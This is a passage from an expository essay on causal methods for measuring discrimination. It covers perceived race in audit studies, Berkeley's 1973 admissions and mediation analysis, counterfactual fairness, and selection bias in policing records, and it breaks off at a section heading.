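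Perception cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. In a graph where race affects hiring both directly and through an applicant's qualifications, the current recruiter's perception of her race can account for the direct arrow, but it did not affect how she got her qualifications.

Weinberger then raises a puzzle about intervening on the name. Write C for race, S for the name and Y for the callback. In a structural causal model, the name has its own equation, S = f_S(C, ε_S). The operation do(S = "Jamal") replaces that equation, so the name no longer depends on race. Likewise, the experiment assigns names at random, so a name gives no information about who wrote the CV. But the study is informative only because recruiters treat the name as evidence of race, so the intervention seems to destroy the connection on which the experiment relies.

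Weinberger answers that names have to be connected to race outside the experiment, but not within it. Recruiters learned what names indicate about race from real people, and they read the invented CVs in the same way. The researcher also chooses a name the applicant would plausibly have had if his race had been different, rather than an arbitrary one, and leaves the rest of the CV unchanged. Weinberger calls this a signal manipulation and compares it to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The offers are informative even though the label is false, because such labels are mostly true in the ordinary art market.

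The experiment therefore works only if it stays small or secret. If most of the CVs employers received were made up by economists, names would no longer be evidence of race, and a sensible recruiter would ignore the names.

On this account the effect is due to race, and the name is only a way to measure it. A photograph that conveyed the same information should give the same result. The account also covers studies in which nobody alters the signal of race but something blocks it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity in daylight is evidence that officers use race to decide whom to stop.

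Weinberger acknowledges that this approach has limits. After the US presidential debates of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton suffered no discrimination, because people read a smile differently on a man and on a woman. A fairer test would have had him smile less and change every other gesture that people read in a gendered way. Weinberger thinks the question loses its clear causal meaning once the list of things to change has no end. A CV avoids this problem because it gives the recruiter so little information. He also admits that his account can't separate race from class, because a researcher who chooses which signals to change has already decided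 where one ends and the other begins.

He suggests that discrimination by race may require the employer's perception to be accurate. A white applicant whom an employer rejects after mistaking him for Black would then not count as a victim of racial discrimination. Greiner and Rubin's definition of the effect treats this applicant the same as anyone else the employer perceives as Black, which seems closer to what most people would say about his case.

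### When the same traits shape perceived race and the decision

Researchers often have only records of real decisions, without randomisation. Rose, an economist, models this situation. A decision-maker sees a set of characteristics X, which might include skin colour, clothing, accent and criminal record. A "race function" r(X) turns them into a position on a scale from most white to most Black. The decision depends on r(X) and also directly on X, because a judge, for example, may care about a criminal record for its own sake. In this model, discrimination is the part of X's effect on the decision that goes through r(X).

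The race function can depend on things that don't look racial. Rose cites an experiment by Jonathan Freeman and colleagues in which people were more likely to classify the same face as white when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls.

This creates an identification problem, as an invented example with two judges shows. Let s be 1 for a dark-skinned defendant and 0 otherwise, let c be 1 for a defendant with a criminal record and 0 otherwise, and let r be how Black the defendant seems to the judge. To the first judge, both traits make a defendant seem more Black, so r = 0.5s + 0.25c, and she sets bail at $1,000 + $4,000 × r. The second judge perceives race from skin color alone, so r = 0.5s, but he adds $1,000 for a record because he thinks it predicts flight. His bail is $1,000 + $4,000 × r + $1,000 × c. Both formulas come to $1,000 + $2,000s + $1,000c, so the judges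 set the same bail for every defendant. The extra $1,000 for a record is racial discrimination only in the first judge's court, but we can't tell the two judges apart from court records, however many cases they contain.

Controlling for as many characteristics as possible, the usual remedy, can make matters worse. Rose uses a survey of 1,905 Black and white Americans, mostly around 30 years old, that recorded their wages, skin shade and speech. Listeners guessed each speaker's race from the recordings. The Black–white gap in log wages is 0.248 before any controls and 0.047, or 81% smaller, after controlling for demographic characteristics, education and aptitude scores. On the usual reading, this leaves little room for discrimination.

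But the same controls also shrink the difference in how the two groups sound. The gap in the share of listeners who took a speaker to be Black falls from 0.284 to 0.111. So the controls compare people who are closer in skill but who also sound less different in race. If employers judged race only by speech, the right comparison would be the wage gap per unit of perceived difference. That is 0.248 / 0.284 = 0.87 before the controls and 0.047 / 0.111 = 0.42 after them, a fall of about half. The controls reduce the gap in skin shade by only about 5%, however. Nobody knows how employers combine speech and skin shade, so the data don't settle how much of the wage gap the controls explain.

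Rose offers two solutions. A researcher can look for a racial instrument, something that changes perceived race and affects the decision in no other way. A randomly assigned name on a CV qualifies if employers don't separately infer class from it. Alternatively, the researcher can state which factors ought to affect the decision and compare people who are equal on them. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello did this with the Florida Highway Patrol and found that officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers than for white drivers caught at the same speed. Calling this discrimination assumes that speed should decide the penalty and that the driver's manner, for example, should not. Rose openly acknowledges that this is a moral judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, arguing that people often perceive race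 and the other relevant features together, so trying to separate their effects is a mistake.

Researchers now use name-swapping on language models too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to decide which job candidates to interview. Earlier work had suggested that telling models not to discriminate was enough to remove any gaps. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred race from cues such as the candidate's college, which raises Rose's problem again because a college is both a qualification and a racial cue. Models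 are easier to study than recruiters in one respect, because a model can judge the same CV under both names without remembering the other attempt. A researcher can therefore see both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit.

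## How is an attribute's effect split into direct and indirect parts?

When researchers change only the name on a CV, any gap in callbacks comes from how employers respond to the applicant's apparent race or sex. Records of real decisions also reflect earlier effects of race or sex, such as steering people towards certain subjects. The best-known attempt to separate these direct and indirect effects is a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

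### Berkeley's admissions in 1973

In autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), whose author looked for the judge's opinion, reports that the rejected women never sued, although retellings often say they did.

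In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the departments responsible. Each department chose its own students, so a biased committee should have left a gap in its own figures. Few departments had a statistically significant gap, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. The six largest departments received over a third of all applications. Their figures appear in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which takes them from a statistics textbook:

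| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Number of men applying | Number of women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower than men's. About half of the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while more than 90% of the women applied to the other four. If men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same way, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Bickel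 and his co-authors concluded that the committees had been fair on the whole, and that women's upbringing and education had steered them towards crowded fields.

The department is a mediator because sex influences which department people choose, and the department influences their chances of admission. It can't be a confounder of sex and admission, because choosing a department does not affect anyone's sex. Adjusting for department therefore changes the question instead of removing a distortion, as adjusting for a confounder would. The overall gap is about how much worse women fared for being women, whatever the reason, while the comparison within departments is about how committees treated men and women who had applied to the same one.

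### Discrimination as a direct effect

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), argues that lawsuits over hiring are about whether sex influences the decision directly, not how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

He cites a ruling by a US appeals court in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996). The court wrote that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had remained the same". The opinion, in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, shows how the judges understood this. Cathy Carson was white, and so were the supervisor who fired her and the person who replaced her. The lower court thought that her replacement's race ruled out a claim of racial discrimination. The appeal judges disagreed,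 and imagined an employer who keeps white staff ranked in the top half but Black staff only if they rank in the top quarter. A Black worker who ranks between the two cut-offs loses her job because of her race, even if the firm then hires another Black person. (Carson lost anyway, because she gave the court no good reason to think her dismissal had to do with race.)

Pearl reads "everything else" as the values that the other variables already have. For a woman who applied to the invented firm, the test compares the firm's actual decision with Y(0, M(1)), its decision if she were a man with the degree status she has as a woman. The rejected woman without a degree in the earlier example would have had the degree and got the job if she were a man, but the firm would also have rejected a man without the degree. Although the total effect of her sex was that she did not get the job, its direct effect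 was zero, so by the court's test the firm did not discriminate against her.

### The calculation for the invented firm

Averaging over all applicants requires more care because there are several ways to hold the degree fixed. The formulas below describe the change from men (A = 0) to women (A = 1).

The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

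If everyone has the degree, it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.20. If nobody has it, it is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.10.

The natural direct effect lets each person keep the degree status they would have as a man and changes only how the firm treats them:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Since 60% of men have the degree, this is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.16. Men's hiring rate would fall by 16 percentage points if the firm treated their applications as it treats women's.

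The natural indirect effect does the opposite. The firm treats everyone as a man, but each person has the degree status they would have as a woman:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

If men had degrees at the same rate as women, their hiring rate would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, 0.09 below their actual 0.38. The natural indirect effect is therefore −0.09.

The natural direct and indirect effects, −0.16 and −0.09, add up to −0.25, but the total effect is −0.22. The sum and the total differ because a degree raises a man's chance of a job by 0.3 and a woman's by only 0.2. Women are 30 percentage points less likely to have a degree. The natural indirect effect multiplies this gap by the degree's benefit to men, which gives a loss of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but women lose only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

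Pearl's exact identity uses the value to women. It takes the indirect effect of the reverse change, from women to men, which is E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1))]. If women had men's share of degrees and the firm went on treating them as women, it would hire 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22 of them instead of 0.16, so the reverse indirect effect is +0.06. Then

total effect = NDE − reverse NIE = −0.16 − 0.06 = −0.22

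If the degree were worth the same to both sexes, the reverse effect would be +0.09, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect, and the more complicated identity would be unnecessary. The two effects always add up this way in linear models, where the effect of one variable does not depend on the value of another.

Pearl's policymaker, who had to choose between reforming hiring and reforming education, can use the natural effects to compare the two. If the firm handled every application the way it handles men's, women's hiring rate would be 0.29, leaving a gap of 0.09, which is the natural indirect effect. If the schools closed the gap in degrees and the firm did not change, women's hiring rate would be 0.22, leaving a gap of 0.16, which is the natural direct effect. Reforming the firm would therefore remove more of the disparity.

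Adjusting for the degree gives 0.145, which differs in size from the natural direct effect only because the weights come from all applicants, not just the men. Weights from the women alone would give 0.13.

The direct and indirect parts can add up to much less than the total effect. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives an example of a training programme that raises students' chance of passing an exam by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. Without the extra homework, the programme would raise it by 0.32, so about 30% of the full gain depends on the homework. But the extra homework without the programme would raise it by only 0.035, less than 8% of the full gain. Either percentage could be defended as the share of the effect that goes through homework.

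Applying the same formulas to the table of real admissions data from Berkeley's six largest departments gives a total effect of about −0.14 and a natural direct effect of about +0.07. This direct effect means the departments would have admitted about 7 percentage points more men if they had treated them as they treated women. Six of those 7 points come from department A, where women did much better than men but only 108 women applied. The natural indirect effect is −0.14, as large as the whole gap. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the natural direct effect can be zero even when one department favours men and another favours women, because the opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

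### What the split assumes

These calculations use observed rates in place of potential outcomes. For the firm, the formula is

NDE = the sum over m of { E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m] } × P(M = m | A = 0)

This is valid if no hidden factor influences any two of sex, the degree and the decision. Even if sex at conception is as good as random, a hidden factor may still influence both the degree and the decision.

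The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley study, using the applicant's state of residence as the hidden factor. Academic preparation could also be a hidden factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department admits 60% of well-prepared men and 20% of other men, but it admits only 40% of well-prepared women and none of the other women. Half of the men who apply are well prepared. Women expect a hard time there, so only the well-prepared ones apply. The department then admits 40% of both male and female applicants, so its records look fair, even though every woman who applied had a 20-point lower chance of admission than an equally prepared man.

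Bhadane and colleagues re-examined the Berkeley figures while allowing for any hidden factor of this kind. They asked whether the figures could have arisen if sex had no direct effect on admission, in which case they must satisfy a condition Pearl derived in 1995. The condition uses two numbers for each department. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for those who applied there and were rejected. If the two numbers add up to more than 1 for any department, sex must have a direct effect. The sums for all six departments were well below 1, and Bhadane and colleagues concluded that the departments' fairness is "undecidable" from these data.

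The departments would have passed this test even if every committee had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. No department attracted more than a third of the men or of the women, so the sums would still have been below 0.45. An analyst could explain even that pattern without discrimination, by supposing that every applicant would have chosen a different department, with a different result, had their sex been different. By the same reasoning, the controlled direct effect in department A could be anywhere between −0.84 and +0.80. The study therefore shows that the data don't justify confidence that Berkeley's committees were fair, but it provides no evidence that they were unfair. Settling the question would require records of what the committees knew about each applicant.

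Natural effects need a further assumption, which no experiment can check. Suppose an experimenter could assign both sex and degrees at the invented firm. She would learn that the firm hires 30% of women with the degree and 10% of women without it. But the natural direct effect depends on how the firm would treat people as women with the degree status they would have had as men. The experimenter can observe each person only as a woman or as a man, so she can't assign each woman the degree status that woman would have had as a man. James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed this out in 1992, and according to Pearl, researchers then ignored natural effects for nine years.

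Assuming that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) solves the problem. This is called the cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds. It means that whether the firm would hire someone as a woman with a given degree status is independent of whether they would have earned the degree as a man. In a structural causal model, this follows if the noise terms for the degree and for hiring are independent.

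The result depends heavily on this assumption. At one extreme, everyone the firm would hire as a woman with a degree would have earned a degree as a man, and everyone it would hire as a woman without a degree would not have earned one as a man. The natural direct effect is then +0.02. If both patterns are reversed, it is −0.38. All possible experiments on sex and degrees could give the same results in these two cases and in the case where the effect is −0.16. Controlled direct effects don't have this problem, because an experimenter can measure them by assigning both sex and the degree. Separable effects also avoid the assumption, by splitting the attribute into components that act along different paths.

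### Choosing the paths

Hiring usually has more than one mediator, and people may think that only some of them are legitimate. Suppose the invented firm scores its applicants and marks down short people, though height is irrelevant to the job. Women lose 2 points on average for being women, 3 for being shorter and 4 for having fewer degrees. Measured by the direct effect alone, discrimination is 2 points, and measured by the total effect it is 9. Someone who accepts the firm's interest in degrees but not in height would count 5, which is the direct effect plus the effect through height.

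The natural indirect effect can't give this answer, as the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) observes, because it lumps the fair paths together with the unfair ones. A path-specific effect picks out a chosen set of paths. In Pearl's construction, the analyst changes sex wherever it acts along a chosen path and leaves it alone elsewhere. With H for height, the effect of the direct path and the path through height is

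E[Y(1, M(0), H(1)) − Y(0)]

The firm treats the applicant as a woman with a woman's height, but the degree remains what it would have been for a man.

In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu use this split to express a legal distinction. They define direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the attribute to the outcome, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining attributes", such as a postcode that stands in for race. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser likewise argue in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) that discrimination is the presence of certain path-specific effects. Their method can measure discrimination only after people who know the particular field have decided which paths count as discriminatory.

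Some path-specific effects can't be estimated even if there are no hidden common causes. Suppose a person's sex affects which subjects she takes at school, those subjects affect whether she gets the degree, and the firm looks at both the subjects and the degree. To isolate the path from sex through school subjects to the degree and then to hiring, she must have a girl's subjects when they affect her degree and a boy's subjects when the firm reads her CV. No population contains people like that, and the usual assumptions about noise aren't enough to estimate the effect without them. Nabi and Shpitser conclude that in such cases nobody can remove the discrimination without assuming more.

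### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take the opposite approach and exempt no path. Their work concerns predictions by machine-learning systems, such as how a student will do at law school. A prediction Ŷ for a person with attribute a and other characteristics x is counterfactually fair if, for every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

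This is the full statement of the standard behind the law-school model. The hypothetical change of attribute includes every way the person's life would then have been different. Under this standard, the invented firm cannot select on the degree alone, because some men who have the degree would not have had it if they had been women.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data isn't enough to make predictions fair, as an example in "Counterfactual Fairness" shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges this group. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can avoid this by using race and colour together, because including race corrects for the part of the preference that has nothing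 to do with driving.

A prediction is certain to be fair in this sense if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. Few recorded variables are unaffected by sex, so Kusner and colleagues infer the noise terms from the records and base predictions on them. Suppose men average 60 on a test and women 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The model is X = 60 − 10A + U, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and U is the noise term. A woman who scores 55 and a man who scores 65 both have U = 5, so the system should treat them alike.

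### Is it just equal selection rates?

In that example, selecting the people with the highest U takes the same share of men as of women. This is demographic parity, a much older standard that doesn't involve causes. Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the two standards are nearly always the same.

"Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity" proves that if the noise terms are independent of the protected attribute, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Conversely, it takes any predictor that satisfies parity, defines its output as the hidden variable U, and lets a new predictor report U. The attribute doesn't affect U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. In tests on three datasets, two simple methods that adjust predictions so that the groups have the same distribution were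 fairer, more accurate and faster than the algorithms from the original counterfactual fairness paper.

Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, rejects the second proof in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), and his counterexample works for the test scores above. Suppose a person's noise as a man differs from their noise as a woman, with a correlation of ρ between the two. Using each woman's distance from the women's average still gives equal selection rates. But a woman 5 points above that average would, on average, have been only 5ρ points above the men's average if she had been a man. Unless ρ is 1, her prediction would usually have been different, so the predictor satisfies parity but is not counterfactually fair. No experiment could measure ρ, for the same reason that none could show how the hired man would have fared as a woman.

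Silva is right about this direction. Rosenblatt and Witter show that for any predictor with equal rates, one can invent a causal model in which it is fair, and they acknowledge that they are free to choose the model. This doesn't show that the predictor is fair under a model we have reason to believe. Their experiments are also weaker than they look. Silva objects that for one of the original algorithms they used all the characteristics except the protected ones, which is the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

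Their other proof holds up better, but it depends on the condition that nothing preceding the attribute is related to it. Under that condition, counterfactual fairness does require equal rates. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example, that family wealth is related to a child's race without being an effect of it. A counterfactually fair predictor can then use wealth and select unequal shares of each group. Kusner and colleagues anticipated something like this. They suggest that if race is protected, the mother's race should usually be protected too, although Silva stresses that this is a judgment and not part of the definition.

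Berkeley is a case of this kind, and Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity there, even with a hidden factor behind both department choice and admission. By that standard, Berkeley's admission rates of 44.2% for men and 34.6% for women were unfair however the committees behaved. Someone who thinks a university should answer for what steered women towards crowded departments may accept that conclusion, but someone who agrees with the court in *Carson* will not. Kusner and colleagues also describe a version that exempts chosen paths. In the Berkeley setting, it amounts to the comparison within departments or, if there may be a hidden factor, to the test that the data were bound to pass.

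Silva gives more weight to the criticism that a favourable prediction may not benefit the person who receives it. A business owner who faces prejudice from customers is more likely to default on a loan, and a bank that disregards this may leave the owner in debt. Silva responds that governments, charities and banks should share the cost of failure so that it doesn't fall mainly on the applicant.

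Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim's "Causal Fairness Analysis" (2022) divides the observed gap among the mechanisms that produced it. Besides the direct and indirect effects, it includes a spurious part, which comes from causes that the attribute shares with the outcome. In the earlier example of a firm that hires on polish, the whole 9-point gap between white and Black applicants would be spurious if family wealth is treated as associated with race but not caused by it. If family wealth is treated as an effect of race, the same 9 points would be indirect. The method makes the division explicit, but the analyst still has to decide which part each variable belongs to.

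### Direct compared with what?

The philosopher Lily Hu thinks that this decision undermines the idea of a direct effect of race. In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu asks how race affects wages in a country where Black and white workers tend to end up in different parts of the labour market. One analyst draws a single arrow from race to wages and treats the divided labour market as part of how that arrow works. Another draws the worker's position in the labour market as a separate variable between race and wages. They agree on every fact, yet the second finds a smaller direct effect. If discrimination is the direct effect, they disagree about how much discrimination there is, and no data can settle the disagreement.

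The invented firm has the same problem. Suppose its interviewers rate each applicant for "fit", they give women lower ratings than men with the same degree status, and the firm hires strictly on the rating. If the graph leaves out the rating, the natural direct effect of sex is still −0.16. If the graph includes the rating as a mediator, the direct effect is zero, because a man with the same rating would have got the same decision. The firm could then truthfully say that sex had no direct effect on hiring, even though its interviewers rated women lower.

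Greiner's rule about timing offers a reply in this case. The interviewers rate applicants after learning the applicants' sex, so the rating is part of the firm's response and an analyst shouldn't hold it fixed. The analyst can hold the degree fixed because it came earlier. This is a principled way to choose what to hold fixed, but it works only for a single decision-maker and not for the wages of a whole country. Hu would add, correctly, that the rule rests on a moral view about what an employer must answer for, and Greiner says much the same about exonerating decision-makers.

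Hu considers whether researchers could instead define the direct effect as the effect of a particular mechanism, such as hostility towards a racial group. Experiments with names don't isolate that mechanism, because they show only that employers treat people called Jamal worse than people called Greg. If a similar experiment found that employers preferred Katies to Claires, nobody would conclude that they were hostile to Claires as a group. Researchers read the result for Jamal differently because they already know a lot about race. They also match the two CVs on schools and jobs, but not on favourite colour or pets. This choice reflects a view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Hu agrees that treating Jamal worse is discrimination, but denies that equal treatment of identical CVs is all that non-discrimination requires.

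The US National Academies noted in a 2018 report that a police officer who stops a Black pedestrian and not a white one may be responding to nervous behaviour or to the surroundings. An analyst who treats "suspicious behaviour" as its own variable assumes that officers perceive it separately from race. Each such variable reduces the direct effect of race, and enough of them can eliminate it. Hu also doubts that race has separate effects that a model can switch off one at a time, which is part of the wider constructivist case.

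The objection means that anyone who calls the −0.16 the firm's discrimination has already decided that the firm may reward the degree, and has to defend that decision on other grounds. The −0.16 is still meaningful as long as the analyst says that the degree is held fixed. The total effect stays the same however many mediators the analyst draws.

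## What goes wrong when the data come from decisions already made?

The invented firm's records covered everyone who applied, but many records cover only people selected by an earlier decision. A police database lists the people officers stopped but not those they let pass, a prosecutor's files cover only people the police arrested, and a company's pay records cover only the people it hired. If race or sex influenced the earlier decision, then being in the records is a post-treatment variable, and an analyst who uses the records has held it fixed without choosing to. This problem, called post-treatment selection, can reverse the sign of an estimate.

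### An invented town

Suppose police in a town see 100 white and 100 Black civilians. In each group, 20 people are behaving dangerously and 40 are doing something minor, such as jaywalking. The police stop everyone who is behaving dangerously. They also stop the 40 Black civilians doing something minor, but not the 40 white ones. They use force in half of the stops for dangerous behavior and a tenth of the stops for minor behavior, whatever the person's race. They record the person's race and whether an officer used force, but not what the person was doing.

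| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People the police see | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for dangerous behaviour | 20 | 20 |
| Stops for minor conduct | 0 | 40 |
| Uses of force | 10 | 14 |
| Uses of force per 100 stops | 50 | 23 |
| Uses of force per 100 people seen | 10 | 14 |

The police used force on 14 of the Black civilians they saw and only 10 of the white ones. The four extra cases are jaywalkers whom the police would have ignored if they had been white. But in the records, force appears in 23% of stops of Black people and 50% of stops of white people, so anyone who has only the records may conclude that the police are harsher towards white people. The rates are misleading because the minor stops add many people to the Black total but few uses of force. If the police stopped even more Black people for trivial reasons, the rate for Black people would fall further.

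### Which effect of race?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, describe this problem and a partial remedy. Their unit is an encounter, meaning any time police see a civilian. To vary race, they imagine replacing the civilian with someone of another race who behaves comparably at the same place and time. Nobody's race changes, so Holland's objection about identity doesn't arise. The two civilians differ in many ways, including skin tone, dialect and clothing.

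Let A be the civilian's race (1 for Black), M whether the police stop the civilian, and Y whether the police use force. Knox and colleagues distinguish several estimands that studies of policing often leave undefined. In the town, none of them equals the raw difference of −0.27 in the rate of force between stops of Black and white people.

| Estimand | Averaged over | Value in the town |
|---|---|---|
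| Total effect | All 200 encounters | +0.04 |
| Total effect among stops | The 80 stops | +0.05 |
| Total effect among stops of Black people | Those 60 stops | +0.067 |
| Controlled direct effect among stops | The 80 stops, with the stop itself held fixed | 0 |

The middle two figures come from the 40 jaywalkers. The police would not have stopped a white person in the same encounter, so the risk of force would have been 0 instead of 0.1. That difference amounts to four uses of force, divided by 80 stops for one figure and 60 for the other. The controlled direct effect is instead calculated as if the police had to stop the white jaywalker too. They would then have used force a tenth of the time, as they do with Black jaywalkers, so race makes no difference.

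The town's police discriminate in whom they stop but not in what they do afterwards. The zero would matter to a city that wanted to retrain officers in the use of force, while the +0.04 would matter if the city wanted to know whether Black residents face more violence because of their race.

### Correcting the New York figures

Knox and colleagues sort encounters by whether the police would stop the civilian regardless of race, only if Black, only if white, or not at all. The stops of Black people in the town mix the first two kinds, while the stops of white people are all of the first kind. The raw comparison is therefore between Black people who were jaywalking or dangerous and white people who were all dangerous.

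Their correction rests on four assumptions:

- The police use force only on people they stop, and they record every stop.
- They never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if Black.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a Black person.
- Given the recorded circumstances, the civilian's race is as good as random.

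Let ρ be the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened to a white person. Then

effect among stops of Black people = raw difference + ρ × rate of force in stops of white people

In the town ρ is 40/60, so the formula gives −0.267 + 0.667 × 0.5 = +0.067, which is correct. The raw difference subtracts the white rate of 0.5 for every stop of a Black person, but in two-thirds of those stops a white person would have faced no force. The formula adds back the amount wrongly subtracted for those stops.

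The assumptions give only a range for the effect among all stops, because that effect depends on what would have happened to the 20 white people if they had been Black. The records don't show how the 14 uses of force on Black people were split between dangerous and minor stops, so this can't be estimated exactly. In the town, the range is −0.02 to +0.10, which includes the true effect of 0.05 but also zero and negative values.

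Nobody can work out ρ, the share of stops of Black people that were discriminatory, from police records alone, since any value from 0 to just below 1 could have produced the same data. When Knox and colleagues reanalysed the economist Roland Fryer's study of about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, they took ρ from earlier research. One earlier study compared stops with the previous year's arrests for each race, and implied that ρ was at least 32%. Another compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, and implied a minimum of 34%.

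With Fryer's method, about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The correction raised that share to 39% and raised the estimated number of discriminatory handcuffings from 10,000 to about 56,000. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in their table of effects for Black civilians, and that fixing it changed the estimates only slightly.

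The two sources for ρ agree, which is reassuring, although one of them used stops from 1998 and 1999, before the period under study. The formula behind the 39% and the 56,000 can only raise the raw difference, whichever kind of stop is more violent. But for the effect among all stops, the direction of the correction depends on the assumption that force is at least as likely in stops the police would make whatever the civilian's race as in other stops. *Bias both ways*, a note by Macartan Humphreys, gives an example in which this assumption fails. Half the officers are diligent and seldom violent. The other half are lazy and make few stops, but they use force on 90% of the minority civilians they stop. The raw difference is 0.28, larger than the total effect among stops (0.26), the direct effect among stops (0.25) and the total effect (0.12).

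The assumption fails there because violent officers account for half of the discriminatory stops but only a sixth of the others. Humphreys doesn't dispute the proofs. Even in the example, the raw difference understates the effect among stops of minority civilians, which is 0.30. But for the other effects, records can overstate discrimination in some police forces, so anyone using New York's records has to argue that its force isn't one of them.

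### Counting the people whom the police let pass

If researchers knew how many Black and white civilians the police had seen, they could calculate the total effect directly. In the town, they would multiply each group's rate of force among those stopped by the share of that group stopped, then subtract, giving 0.233 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04. Knox and colleagues suggest collecting the missing counts with highway cameras that photograph every passing car, and matching the number plates to police records. Researchers still could not calculate the controlled direct effect from these counts, because an officer's mood or suspicion could influence both the stop and the force.

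Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show that the total effect needs fewer assumptions than Knox and colleagues had used. It doesn't matter whether the police ever stop white people whom they would have let pass if Black, or which kind of stop is more violent. If the researcher wants a ratio of risks instead of a difference, the absolute number of encounters isn't necessary either:

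ratio of risks = (rate of force in Black stops ÷ rate in white stops) × (Black people stopped per white person stopped ÷ Black people seen per white person seen)

For the town this is (0.233 ÷ 0.5) × (3 ÷ 1) = 1.4, which matches 14 uses of force against 10.

They also warn against using the effect among stops to judge the effect on everyone. In another invented town, 900 white and 100 Black residents each encounter the police once. In 30% of encounters the police would stop the person only if that person were Black, in 20% only if the person were white, and in the rest not at all. They stop 30 Black and 180 white people and use force on half of each group. Being Black raises a resident's risk of force from 0.10 to 0.15. But most of the people in the records are white and would not have been stopped if they had been Black, so the average effect of being Black among stops is −0.36. That figure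 would hardly change if the police were slightly rougher with Black people after a stop, even though they would then be discriminating against Black people both in whom they stop and in how they use force.

In the New York data, the rate of force was 1.29 times as high in stops of Black people as in stops of white people. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for who gets stopped, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey they used to estimate the racial mix of the people police see. Neither survey records how often police see people. One describes the residents of the metropolitan area, and the other covers a national sample's contact with the police. If concentrated patrols meant that officers saw each Black resident three times as often as each white one, the 13.6 would fall to about 4.5. That would still be far above 1.29, so it seems safer to conclude that the raw ratio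 is too low than to accept any particular replacement.

Figures for individual precincts are less reliable. The Central Park precinct has 25 residents, and nearly everyone the police see there comes from elsewhere. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) therefore stresses the importance of data on people's movements.

### When somebody else makes the next decision

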